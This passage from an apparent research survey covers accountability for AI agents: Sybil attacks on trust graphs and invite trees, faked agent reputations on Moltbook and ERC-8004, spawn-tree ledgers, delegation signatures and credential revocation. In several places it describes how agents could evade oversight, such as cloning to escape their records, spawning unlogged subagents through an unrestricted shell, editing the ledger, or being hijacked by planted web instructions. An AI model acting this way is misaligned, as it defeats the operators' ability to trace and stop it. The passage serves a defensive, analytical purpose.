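Leibo and colleagues look to maritime law for an alternative. When a ship causes great damage, its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts let victims sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can seize the ship and sell it. They suggest giving some agents a limited legal personhood so that courts could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. This would give the law something to act against, and it doesn't depend on any claim that the agent is conscious.

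An agent would need assets for this to help a victim. Leibo and colleagues borrow another idea from Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, for doing business. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would require an agent to have money or insurance to cover the damage it may do. The Roman limit would be a bad rule for agents whose principals can still be found. If Riverside could put $1,000 in A's fund and owe nothing more, a victim who lost $50,000 would be no better off than Lakeview's customer, and the law would protect Riverside. A safer rule would limit victims to the fund only when nobody can find a principal.

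Software is also harder to arrest than a ship because it can copy itself and keep running elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent facing a penalty could escape its record by cloning itself and getting new credentials. They discuss registering agents, tying a substantial deposit to each identity and recording which agent created which, so that a copy cannot easily escape the original's record. A court could then cancel the agent's registration, and companies that supply models could refuse to serve it. Like the controls proposed for A-corps, this would work mainly on agents that depend on registered businesses for computing, models or payments.

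## How attackers get into invite trees and trust graphs

Invite trees and trust propagation both depend on links to honest members being hard for attackers to get. Supporters expect such links to stay scarce because people mostly know whom they are dealing with. Critics reply that people accept strangers far more readily than the theory assumes, and that an AI agent can approach thousands of people with a different story for each. Much of the dispute is about what share of an attacker's requests honest people accept.

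### One request in a hundred, or one in ten

In *SoK* (2013), Alvisi, Clement and colleagues tested how much this number matters. They took a 2007 snapshot of Facebook users in New Orleans, with 63,392 people and 816,886 links, and treated everyone in it as honest. They gave an imaginary attacker an exact copy of the network, made up entirely of Sybils, so that the copy's internal structure couldn't reveal that it was fake. The attacker proposed one link to an honest person for every link in the original network, and honest people accepted a fixed share of them.

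They measured the effect on conductance, which describes how well a graph's parts are connected. For a group of members, it is the number of links leaving the group divided by the sum of all its members' link counts. The conductance of the whole graph is the lowest value for any group that holds no more than half of the graph's total, so it describes the weakest boundary anywhere in the graph. When honest people accept 1% of proposals, the boundary between people and Sybils has this conductance:

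8,119 / (2 × 816,886 + 8,119) ≈ 0.005

| Proposals accepted | Attack edges | Conductance of the boundary between people and Sybils | Estimated conductance of the whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | – | 0.020 |
| 1% | 8,119 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 81,434 | 0.047 | 0.020 |

At 1%, the boundary around the Sybils is the weakest in the graph, so a program that searches for weak boundaries will find the Sybils. At 10%, that boundary is more than twice as strong as the weakest one, which might instead separate two universities whose students have few friends in common. A program that searches the whole graph for its weakest boundary would then cut off one group of honest people from another and leave the Sybils where they are.

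The stronger attack needed only about 1.3 attack edges per Sybil. In a network of Wikipedia editors, the same attack even raised the estimated conductance, from 0.048 to 0.053, because links scattered at random strengthen every boundary a little. Alvisi and colleagues also prove a general version of the result. If φ is the conductance of the honest network and m its number of links, an attacker can keep the overall conductance close to φ with roughly this many attack edges:

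φ × m × log(1/φ)

For the New Orleans graph, this is about 64,000, between the two attacks in the table, although the proof leaves out constant factors. Other features are even easier to imitate. An attacker can reproduce the usual mix of popular and obscure accounts without any attack edges. Conductance is therefore the best signal in the graph, but a 10% acceptance rate is enough to hide it. SybilLimit worked well on the Facebook graph at 1% acceptance but quickly got worse at higher rates.

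### What attackers did on real networks

Unlike the imaginary attacker, attackers on Renren, a Chinese social network, mostly didn't link their fake accounts (Sybils) to one another. According to Alvisi and colleagues, Yang and co-authors found isolated Sybils there, each with many links to honest users, and no large clusters.

This simple approach defeats every method that looks for a weak boundary around a group, because there is no group. When Alvisi and colleagues simulated it on the Facebook graph, a randomly chosen honest user outranked a randomly chosen Sybil 45% of the time under SybilLimit and 44% under SybilGuard, which is worse than chance. Three other methods, including the one Alvisi and colleagues recommend, scored between 34% and 49%.

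On Tuenti, by contrast, Cao and colleagues found large clusters of fake accounts joined to honest users by a limited number of links, as the theory predicts. But they used SybilRank, which is good at finding such clusters. Some of Tuenti's other accounts were also fake, and the team kept their number confidential, so Tuenti may have had many Renren-style Sybils too.

In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues measured how often people accept friend requests from strangers. Their software ran 102 fake Facebook profiles for eight weeks. The profiles first sent requests to users picked at random, who accepted about one in five. They then sent requests to friends of the people who had accepted, and about three in five of these succeeded. Both rates are well above the 10% that hid the attack in New Orleans.

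Those bots long predated today's language models. An agent that can read a profile, mention a shared interest and answer follow-up questions should do at least as well, and the suspected spammers on Kingsbury's Mastodon server had already fooled its volunteers. But the Facebook users faced no penalty for accepting a request. The experiment shows that ordinary social links are a poor basis for trust, as Yu also believed, but not how many people would invite a stranger if their own account were at stake.

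### Members who accept anyone

A few careless members can be enough to let an attacker in. In *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (2016), Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu call attacks like those on Renren "periphery attacks", because the Sybils resemble the many honest people at the edge of a network who have few links. In their model, a random fraction of honest members will link to anybody and the rest always refuse. An attacker can find the gullible members by asking, then attach as many Sybils to them as it likes.

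Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million members are gullible, and Mallory links 50 Sybils to each. He now has 50,000 attack edges, even though the other 999,000 members have never accepted a fake. SybilLimit lets in about ten Sybils per attack edge in a network of this size, so its guarantee would allow him up to 500,000 Sybils.

Schoenebeck and colleagues therefore try to identify only well-connected members at the network's core as honest, without admitting any Sybils, and leave the periphery undecided. Their method relies on many of an honest person's friends being close to one another in the network, since friends tend to live nearby, share a background or hold similar views. A Sybil whose friends are gullible people scattered across the network doesn't fit this pattern. To fit it, the Sybil would have to win many links within a single circle, where most people refuse.

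The argument depends on gullible people being spread at random. If they cluster, for example in a hobby group whose members accept anyone who shares the hobby, a Sybil can join the graph there. A persuasive agent could also win over people who would have refused a cruder approach.

Knowing only the core may be enough for a platform that counts votes or recommends products, since it can ignore everyone else. But knowing the core helps little in deciding whether to admit a newcomer, who always starts at the periphery. For tasks such as stopping spam, Schoenebeck and colleagues would add other tools, including user reports and limits on what new accounts can do.

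### Local whitelists and layered checks

Alvisi and colleagues propose replacing global detection with local whitelists. Ana would get a ranked list, as long or as short as she needs, of accounts well connected to her own community. A program makes the list by running a random walk that starts from Ana and has a small chance at every step of jumping back to her. It ranks accounts by how often the walk visits them, divided by their number of links. The jumps keep the walk near Ana, so the quality of her list depends mainly on how many links lead out of her community and much less on weak boundaries elsewhere in the network.

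In a close-knit community with few outside links, almost any member can provably serve as the starting point for a list made up almost entirely of other members. On the Facebook graph, these lists performed about as well at 5% acceptance as SybilLimit did at 1%. They also worked without first removing people who had few links.

However, Ana learns little about anyone outside her community, so a stranger's absence from her list is no evidence against them. A platform could merge lists from many starting points, as SybilRank in effect does, but a starting point next to some attack edges might push Sybils to the top. The lists also fail against isolated Sybils like those on Renren, where they scored only 37%.

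That failure is the reason for layered checks. Yang and co-authors found that honest people rejected most friend requests from Renren's Sybils, and that a Sybil's friends rarely knew one another. They suggested flagging accounts that have fewer than half their requests accepted and whose friends share fewer than 1% of the possible links with each other. According to Alvisi and colleagues, this rule caught more than 98% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of honest users.

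An attacker can get around a check on how often friend requests succeed by having Sybils befriend one another, but this makes them easier to find by other means. Suppose a Sybil sends ten requests to honest people and one accepts. To reach a success rate of 50%, it must send eight more requests to other Sybils, all of which accept, so that nine of its 18 requests succeed. It then has eight links to Sybils and one to an honest person. If thousands of Sybils do the same, they form the kind of cluster that SybilRank and local whitelists can detect.

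How well this works depends on the acceptance rate again. With the threshold at 50%, the rule requires the following:

| Share of requests that honest people accept | Links to other Sybils needed per attack edge |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
| 50% or more | 0 |

The acceptance rate for Boshmaf's bots was near the second row when they sent requests to strangers and beyond the last row when they sent them to friends of friends. If language models raise acceptance rates, the check on requests will stop forcing Sybils to connect to each other at about the time it is most needed. A platform could set a higher threshold, but it would then flag more honest people whose requests are often declined.

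### Invitations for sale

Mallory needs only one invitation to join an invite tree, and doesn't have to earn anyone's trust to get it. People sold Gmail invitations online in 2004 and Bluesky invitations in 2023, when both services were hard to join. An invitation code works for whoever holds it, so the tree records a sale to a stranger the same way it records a favor to a colleague.

A market for invitations caps Friedman and Resnick's c, the price of a new name. If an invitation sells for $20 and a spam account earns $50 before moderators ban it, Mallory makes $30 each time and has no reason to stop. The seller may lose an account for inviting a spammer, but someone who was about to leave the platform won't mind much. Mallory can also keep a dummy account just to sponsor the others.

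An attacker who steals an account doesn't need a willing seller, and the account comes with a respectable sponsor, a history and friends. The average user in the New Orleans graph had about 26 links, so each theft would give the attacker about 26 attack edges. Alvisi and colleagues tested a similar attack by turning random honest accounts into Sybils until they had 50,000 attack edges, which would take roughly 1,900 thefts. They then added newly created accounts, for a total of 10,000 Sybils. Their local lists separated honest accounts from Sybils almost perfectly, and did better than SybilLimit and SybilGuard. So a trust graph can withstand a large theft if the attacker uses the stolen accounts to support many new ones, but some attackers may need only the stolen accounts.

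Invite trees have a simpler defense, which is to limit invitations. Suppose every account can invite five others once it is 70 days old, the waiting period at Lobsters, and Mallory buys a single invitation. After 350 days, his branch could contain this many accounts:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906

With two invitations per account, the branch would contain only 63 accounts. But it would still double every 70 days, so a limit on each member only slows the attack. A limit on the whole branch would be more effective. For example, a platform could stop a branch at 50 accounts until a moderator has reviewed it, and Mallory would have to buy another invitation to start a new one. However, popular sponsors who bring in many good members would also reach the limit, and the community would grow more slowly.

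### Patient accounts

Waiting periods work best against attackers in a hurry. One person would find it tedious to make polite, mildly useful contributions from a thousand accounts for 70 days, but agents could do it while their operator does something else. This weakens the convention that newcomers must earn trust, because an operator with a stock of already trusted accounts can abandon one and switch to the next.

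Attackers were willing to spend years earning trust even before AI agents could do it for them. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a widely used file compression program, for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden back door to the software. Until then, a sponsor who had vouched for Jia Tan would have had good reason to be pleased with the choice.

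An attacker can also earn trust at something easy and use it for something else. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study platforms that assign tasks to agents according to their record. An agent may have done few jobs of one type, so a platform may also count its record in related skills, with less weight:

trust = Σ (w × n × o) / Σ (w × n)

Here n is the number of jobs the agent has done in a skill, o is its average score from 0 to 1, and w is how much that skill counts toward the new task. Suppose the task is translation. An honest agent has done 50 translations with an average score of 0.9, so its trust is 0.9. Mallory's agent has never translated anything, but it has corrected the spelling of one text perfectly, and spelling counts with a weight of 0.1:

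(0.1 × 1 × 1.0) / (0.1 × 1) = 1.0

Mallory's agent gets the job despite the low weight, which cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In one of Xia and Wang's tests, such an attack raised the platform's average shortfall relative to always choosing the best agent from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Verifying identities would not have prevented this, because the record is genuine. A better defense is to ignore an agent's record in related skills if it has no record in the skill that matters. Mallory's agent would then have to do some translation first, which makes the attack harder but still possible.

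### Who is behind Moltbook's agents?

Attackers who control thousands of agents are hard to count from outside. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers got very different figures for the number of people involved.

| Period | Unit of count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 31, 2026 | Human accounts and registered agents in the platform's database | About 17,000 accounts and 1.5 million agents |
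| January 27 to February 10 | Accounts on X listed as owners of agents | 18,651, of which 30.9% had no followers |
| January 27 to March 9 | X handles linked to agents' profiles | 106,916, of which 99.99% had one agent and 71.1% had a default picture and no description |

The first figures come from the security company Wiz, which found the database unprotected. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports them and is the source of the second count. The third comes from *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026).

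These counts can all be right. Registering an agent took one automated request, with no login and at first no limit on how many a person could send. A human was supposed to verify the agent afterwards by email and a post on X. Most of the 1.5 million registrations were therefore probably never used, and Li found only 55,932 agents that had posted by February 10. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted handles linked to the profiles they could collect, over a period that ran almost a month longer, as the platform grew.

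The data from Zerhoudi and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that nearly every agent had its own human and that there were no bot farms. An X handle is another easily created name, so one person could verify 100 agents through 100 handles and produce exactly the pattern they found. The many blank profiles are consistent with this explanation, but also with thousands of curious people opening X accounts just to try Moltbook.

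Other evidence points to shared operators. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that 13.7% of 27,269 agents active up to February 5 showed signs of coordination, such as similar names, matching hours of activity or duplicate posts. One operation posted the same text, meant to create cryptocurrency tokens, 2,411 times under 136 names. Li found that 31.0% of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups with nearly identical names. That share probably overstates common ownership, since one of the largest groups consists of 125 agents named after GPT, and many people could have chosen such names independently.

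Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected up to February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and Li attributes the accounts to one operator. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so several people may have been involved, or one person may have used many different prompts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the links between commenters and authors ran in both directions. A trust graph that counted only two-way links would have ignored most of this noise, though operators could get around that by telling their agents to reply to one another.

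From February 8, Moltbook also limited each new agent to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. But because the limit applied to each agent, someone with 136 agent accounts could still publish 408 posts on the first day.

### Ratings for less than a cent

ERC-8004 is a public registry on several blockchains where anyone can list an agent and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. It has no sponsors or seeds, so it shows what can happen when strangers build reputations without them. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected the registry's records from the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

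An owner can get around the ban on rating one's own agent by opening a new wallet. To find such wallets, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent each reviewer money, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A flag is not proof, because strangers can share a source, for instance if they bought their first coins from the same seller. But some groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain unless the same person controlled the wallets. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one of the wallets then became permanently inactive.

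Ethereum's more credible agents were more likely to have feedback from flagged reviewers. Of the 253 rated agents with a valid file and at least one listed service, 205 (81.0%) had such feedback, compared with 26.4% of all 1,559 rated agents on Ethereum. Of those 205, 61 had no other feedback. For the other 144, removing the flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points, compared with 11.0 points for all rated Ethereum agents with mixed feedback.

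The pattern differs on the other two blockchains, where removing flagged feedback left most rated agents with no feedback at all (77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base). Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the removal raised the median score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Much of the flagged activity on these two blockchains looks like automatic mass rating, and it is unclear whom it was meant to benefit.

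Submitting a rating cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. For the typical agent rated on a scale of 0 to 100, one more top score was enough to raise the average to 90. Reviewers could attach proof that they had paid for the agent's services, but the registry did not check it. On Base, 92.6% of the reviews with such proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reviews without evidence.

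Buying a reputation may be even easier than faking one. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and ratings are attached to the agent's ID number, so Mallory could apparently buy an identity with a good record instead of waiting to build one.

Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings tied to a payment or task that the registry can verify, and making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. They also recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per wallet, and extending the ban on self-review to all wallets funded from the same source. That would have stopped the operator with 80 wallets. But an attacker can respond by funding each wallet from a separate source, and the registry would then need another way to identify the principal.

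## Whether responsibility can be traced through subagents

People can sell invitations without the platform knowing, but launching a subagent leaves less room for this kind of deception. A cannot start A2 unless some program carries out the request, and that program can record A as the parent when it does. Such a record would be more reliable than any human invitation system, which is the best argument for extending an invite tree downward into a spawn tree. An investigator could then trace A2 back through A and Ana to Riverside.

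The record needs only a few details. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that servers log every job one agent gives another. Its sample entry lists both agents, the permissions, the time, the outcome and the ID of the task that made the call. An investigator could follow those IDs from A2's post back to Ana's first instruction. Skeptics doubt that the logs will contain every link.

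### How L3M records a launch

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system developed at Amazon that makes the spawn tree part of how agents run. L3M is a harness, meaning the software that turns a model's requests into actions and returns the results. When A wants a subagent, it must ask the harness, which looks up A's permissions in a ledger and applies these rules:

1. A2's permissions must lie within A's. If A may use three websites and requests a fourth for A2, the harness refuses the whole request and doesn't trim it.
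2. A2's budget is a loan from A's. L3M counts the budget in calls to a language model.
3. A2's name sits under A's. If A is called ana/ads, A2 might be ana/ads/notice, so the name itself shows the line of descent.

Suppose Ana gives A 100 calls. A uses 10 and lends 30 each to A1 and A2.

Left for A: 100 − 10 − 30 − 30 = 30

If A then tries to lend 40 to A3, the harness blocks the loan. This kind of accounting would also stop subagents from collectively overspending, a problem that GLEIF's payment proposal does not solve. L3M counts model calls, but the same method would work for dollars.

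Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They prove that a subagent's permissions at launch never exceed its parent's and that no agent can grant itself more. Their proof about budgets covers one batch of loans but not later loans and repayments. The proofs also do not limit how far a human can widen a subagent's permissions after launch.

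The ledger reliably shows which agent requested a launch, but not why. If a web page with planted instructions hijacks A and makes it start A2, the ledger correctly lists A as the parent but has no entry for whoever wrote the page. The ledger is also stored on Riverside's own machines, so a stranger harmed by A2 would need Riverside's cooperation, or a delegation chain attached to the post, to connect the post to Ana.

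### Subagents outside the record

A harness can record only the launches that pass through it. L3M has a permission called "wild" that gives an agent an unrestricted command line on its host computer. With this permission, A could start an ordinary program that calls a model and does A2's job, and the ledger would not record it. A could also edit the ledger. By default, a second model reviews each command, and a human decides only if that model and the agent still disagree. Eisenach and colleagues exclude this command line from their security guarantees.

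If an unrecorded A2 opens its own account on a website, nobody answers for what it does unless Ana comes forward. If A2 uses Riverside's key, the site can trace the act to Riverside but can't tell whether Ana, A or A2 was responsible. Shared keys are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. A shared key makes it hard to stop one agent without stopping all of them, but a victim at least has a company to hold responsible.

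A reasonable default would be to hold the last principal on record responsible for whatever happens beyond that point. If A posts an accusation that an unrecorded helper wrote, Ana or Riverside should answer for it as if A had written it. Ana would then have a reason to keep good records, because she could not shift the blame to anyone else without them. The rule fails only when the record contains no principal.

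### Work handed to another company

Suppose A gives the job to A2, but Northgate now runs A2. Riverside can log that it sent a job, and Northgate can log that it received one. But each company controls its own log, and after an accusation, each has a reason to blame the other.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, would have both companies sign the link between A and A2. In simpler designs, only the company receiving the job signs, so a thief with Northgate's key could have A2 do something harmful and then produce a record naming A as its parent. With two signatures, the false record fails because Riverside never signed it. The company running an agent also signs a fingerprint of each text the agent releases, so a victim can show which company released those exact words.

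The extra checks add little time. In a test on one computer, all 30 genuine tasks passed, in an average of 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without the signatures. The verifier also rejected a false claim made with only the receiving company's key. But two dishonest companies can sign whatever they like, and the design doesn't protect a system in which anybody can register as a company. It therefore needs a registry that controls admission, and sponsors for companies could help with that.

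Two signatures prove that Riverside gave Northgate the job but do not determine who should pay. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, describes a shipping carrier's agent that reserves a port slot for more than the original customer's limit. The customer's agent is three links away, and nobody can easily undo the reservation. Under RAILS, each agent's record reflects its own work and whom it chose to hire. This division is sensible as long as the record belongs to a company that cannot discard it as easily as it can delete an agent. Riverside would be responsible for choosing Northgate and for the instructions it gave, and Northgate for how A2 carried them out.

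### Why logins lose the principal

OAuth handles the step from Ana to A well. Otsuka and colleagues explain that it assumes a person is present to consent and that access passes once, from that person to a single program.

These assumptions fail when A passes the job to A2. A could lend A2 its token, which would make A2 look exactly like A. Or A2 could use its own token, which might not mention Ana. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this happens in practice. One agent summarizes the user's task and gives part of it to another. The second agent then calls a tool with a genuine credential that identifies the software but not the user, and nothing connects that credential to what the user approved.

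OAuth's rules for exchanging one token for another do include an "actor" field that can list the agents a job has passed through. Three drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026 explain why this is not enough:

- Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, points out that the entries for earlier actors are "informational only", so they do not limit what the latest agent may do.
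- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add that the field omits the limits set at each step. The login server also writes it alone, with no signature from the agent that passed on the job.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that there are no common rules for preserving the list through several exchanges.

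Each draft proposes a fix, but none is yet a standard. Another obstacle, according to Otsuka and colleagues, is that websites describe permissions in different terms. One site may have a permission called "post notices" and another may have one called "write content", and software cannot reliably tell whether the first is narrower than the second. The group concluded in April 2026 that no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorized a particular act by the third or fourth agent in a chain.

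### Turning away agents without a chain

Supporters of spawn trees can reply that a website can refuse every agent without a full chain, and A then gains nothing there by starting A2 in secret. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should admit only agents whose registration ties them to an identified person or company. It argues that current protocols can show that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

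For this to work, a site first has to recognize agents. It would not ask for a chain from an agent that uses an ordinary browser and claims to be human, and the applicants on Kingsbury's Mastodon server show how hard it can be to spot one. Sites would also need a common format and registries they all trust. Enough sites would have to take part, including blog hosts, or A2 could publish its accusation somewhere else.

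Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict refusal could make records worse. Employees often use agents for legitimate work without getting company credentials, and if official systems block those agents, the employees may switch to unlogged channels. Otsuka and colleagues suggest researching ways to reserve strong checks for risky actions. For example, a site could let any agent read its pages but require a chain before an agent posts or pays. That seems better than refusing all unidentified agents, since A2 cannot publish an accusation just by reading.

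### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Ana might replace A2 with a newer version, run two copies of it to save time, or restore yesterday's version after a fault. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that each of these steps can create extra authority even if every agent obeys its own limits. If an agent with a budget of 100 makes two copies and each inherits the full budget, the copies can spend 200. L3M's rule that a copy's permissions can be no wider than the original's would not stop two copies from each posting the one notice Ana approved.

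Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger outside the agents' control. It treats every copy or new version as a separate agent and records its parent. Suppose A2 has spent $15 of its $20.

| Change to A2 | Without the ledger | With the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a new version | Both versions may be active for a while | The old version stops at the moment the new one starts |
| Two copies | Each copy may have $5, or $10 in total | The original stops and the copies share its $5 |
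| Return to a version from before the spending | The restored version may have $20 again | The restored version has at most $5 |

The ledger also makes whitewashing harder. If Ana withdraws an agent's authority, all its descendants lose theirs too, including any that were offline at the time. A descendant that comes back online a week later fails the next check, and restoring an old version does not restore its old permissions. Ana stays answerable for every recorded copy, since each can be traced back to her.

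Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases and ran them through two versions of their system. All 64 results were as intended, with 28 requests allowed and 36 refused. The tests show that the program follows its rules, but they don't show how it would handle thousands of real agents. The guarantees hold only if every copy is recorded and every protected action passes through a checkpoint. If somebody steals A2's files and its key and runs a copy elsewhere, a website that relies only on the key will attribute the thief's acts to Riverside. Otsuka and colleagues note that tying a key to particular hardware makes such copying harder but not impossible.

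### One subagent with two parents

Suppose Riverside runs A2 again, but A2 also posts notices for B, one of Northgate's agents. An invite tree can't represent this arrangement, because each member has only one sponsor. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) found agents with more than one parent when they examined 28 applications that others had built with LangGraph, a toolkit for combining agents. Such agents appeared in 31 of the 47 diagrams they extracted of how work moved between agents.

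Each post also needs a record of the job it belonged to, because a list of A2's parents would not show who is answerable for that post. If A2 published the accusation while working for A, responsibility traces to Ana and Riverside. If it was working for B, responsibility traces to Northgate, although Riverside may share the blame because it runs A2.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes recording which sponsor's authority each piece of work uses and requiring an explicit switch before the work can continue under another sponsor. Otherwise, an agent could use one sponsor's authority to finish a job that another had canceled, and the first sponsor might have to answer for work it never ordered.

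### Cutting a branch or a link

Tracing A2 is of limited use if nobody can stop it. In L3M, revoking an agent's authority removes its whole branch. When A retires, the harness also retires all of A's descendants, starting with the most distant. It deletes their permissions but keeps their logs, so an investigator can still read what they did.

Branch revocation works well when every agent has one parent, but it can stop a shared agent that somebody else still needs. VERA withdraws a single link instead and stops only the agents that no longer have any valid path from a trusted starting point. If G is the full set of links and R the links withdrawn, the agents that lose their authority are:

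reach(G) \ reach(G without R)

Here reach(G) means everyone with a path from a starting point, and the backslash means "except for". Take these links, with Riverside and Northgate as the starting points:

Riverside → Ana → A → A1

A → A2 → A3

Northgate → B → A2

| Links withdrawn | Agents stopped by branch revocation | Agents stopped by link revocation |
|---|---|---|
| A → A2 | A2, A3 | None |
| Ana → A | A, A1, A2, A3 | A, A1 |
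| A → A2 and B → A2 | A2, A3 | A2, A3 |

In the second row, Ana shuts down A because it is wasting money. Branch revocation also stops A2 and A3, which Northgate still relies on, while link revocation leaves them running.

The case in the last row is easy to program incorrectly. A program that evaluates the two withdrawals separately will stop nobody, because each time it will find that A2 still has another parent. Liu and colleagues tested this mistake on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated networks, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets.

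The better method depends on why somebody is withdrawing authority. If A's job is finished, there is no reason to interrupt Northgate's. But if A2 has published a false accusation, the right response is to cut every link into A2, even if B's link is valid. Mallory could also exploit VERA's rule by having two front companies authorize the same agent, so that it survives when either one withdraws. Liu and colleagues accept that some situations, such as a stolen key, call for stopping an agent completely. Their rule does not cover agents that need approval from several parents at once.

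### How VERA performed

For their main test, Liu and colleagues ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph. This produced 2,000 signed records of one agent passing work to another. Thirteen of the combinations had an agent with several parents. In eight, agents from different organizations shared a subagent.

Liu and colleagues then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single link. VERA stopped the right agents every time, which is unsurprising because they define "right" by VERA's own rule. Branch revocation stopped exactly the right agents in only 35.7% of cases. In all 320 withdrawals that involved a shared agent, it stopped that agent even though it had another valid parent.

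A method that followed links only within one organization was right in 49.0% of cases. It missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the effects should have reached another organization. For example, if Ana withdrew agent A's authority, this method could stop A but miss a subagent that another company runs.

VERA also rejected all 500 withdrawals signed by someone without the right to make them and all 260 attempts to hide a link that would have kept an agent active. On a generated network of 2,000 agents, a website could check the proof of who had lost authority in about half a second.

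The 20 repetitions mostly show that the software is stable, so the evidence about how work is shared comes from 25 cases that the researchers designed themselves. The 28 outside applications provide a partial check. Only 18 of their 47 diagrams were suitable for the test, because the others contained loops, but the two methods disagreed on 54.9% of the links in those 18. Real systems therefore seem to share agents often enough for the choice of method to matter. VERA does not settle how news of a withdrawal reaches every website in time.

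### Credentials that lapse

Credentials can be set to expire unless somebody renews them, so that stopping an agent doesn't depend on how quickly news of a cancellation spreads. Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026) describes "zombie agents" that keep working for minutes or hours after their operator has shut them down, because the usual ways of canceling a credential require contact with a central server. The paper proposes making A2's credential depend on regular signals from A. When A stops sending them, the credential lapses, and a website can detect this with a stored public key and its own clock. Yakung's *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (2026) also proposes short-lived credentials, and a subagent's credential can never outlast its parent's.

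Liu and colleagues suggest a simple way to estimate how much an agent can still do after a withdrawal:

remaining acts = acts per minute × (minutes until the credential expires + minutes for the news to arrive)

If A2 posts twice a minute, its credential lasts ten minutes, and the news takes one minute to arrive, A2 could publish 22 more posts. With a one-minute credential, it could publish four. But short lifetimes also make legitimate work easier to interrupt, since A2 would stop halfway through a job if A crashed or lost its connection. And if A is the agent causing trouble, it can keep renewing A2's credential until Ana cuts off A.

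### Work already under way

Even an expired credential may not stop an action A2 has already started. Suppose A2 schedules its post for tomorrow morning, and Ana discovers the accusation tonight. She cancels the task, withdraws the credential and sees A2's program close. But the post is already in the website's queue, and the website may not check the credential again before publishing it.

Existing tools give Ana limited help. *Airlock* (2026) compares the built-in controls of several systems for running agents. In A2A, a protocol that lets different companies' agents work together, an operator can ask to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". CrewAI, a toolkit for combining agents, has no command to stop or cancel a run, only limits on time and steps.

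In their paper on revocation, Zhu and Wang propose that every service involved also add a "fence", which checks each action at the point where it takes effect and refuses any that relies on the withdrawn authority. Their system then accounts for messages still traveling between services and reports that the work has stopped, that it has not, or that its status is unknown. In their tests, delayed actions still went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew authority without a fence. Withdrawing authority and using a fence together blocked them in two other runs.

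If Northgate runs A2 and provides no evidence about its queue, the system can only report the queue's state as unknown. Ana can prove that she asked Northgate to stop, and when she asked. Riverside should still be responsible for what A2 did before that request, but if Northgate ignored the request, Northgate should bear most of the responsibility for what A2 published afterwards.

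## Whether penalizing sponsors changes what they do

Tracing A2's acts to Ana and Riverside helps prevent harm only if the consequences make sponsors and principals more careful. Supporters of sponsor penalties expect members to choose newcomers better and monitor them afterwards, while critics expect members to stop inviting people. Banks that lend to the poor have faced the same question for decades, because many make borrowers responsible for one another's loans. Economists have studied what happens when a bank changes that rule.

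### What neighbors know

The best-known example of penalizing sponsors is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh. According to *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990), the bank made loans averaging about $70 to groups of about five people who had chosen one another. The whole group was responsible for each loan, and nobody in it could borrow again until the existing loans were repaid. About 2% of loans defaulted, compared with 60% to 70% at some other lenders. Stiglitz attributes much of this difference to peer monitoring, in which neighbors watch how a borrower uses the money because they will have to pay if the loan fails.

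In a simplified example, Ben owes a bank $110. He can invest the loan in a safe project with a 90% chance of bringing in $150, or a risky one with a 60% chance of bringing in $175. If the project fails, he has nothing and the bank takes the loss.

Safe: 0.9 × ($150 − $110) = $36

Risky: 0.6 × ($175 − $110) = $39

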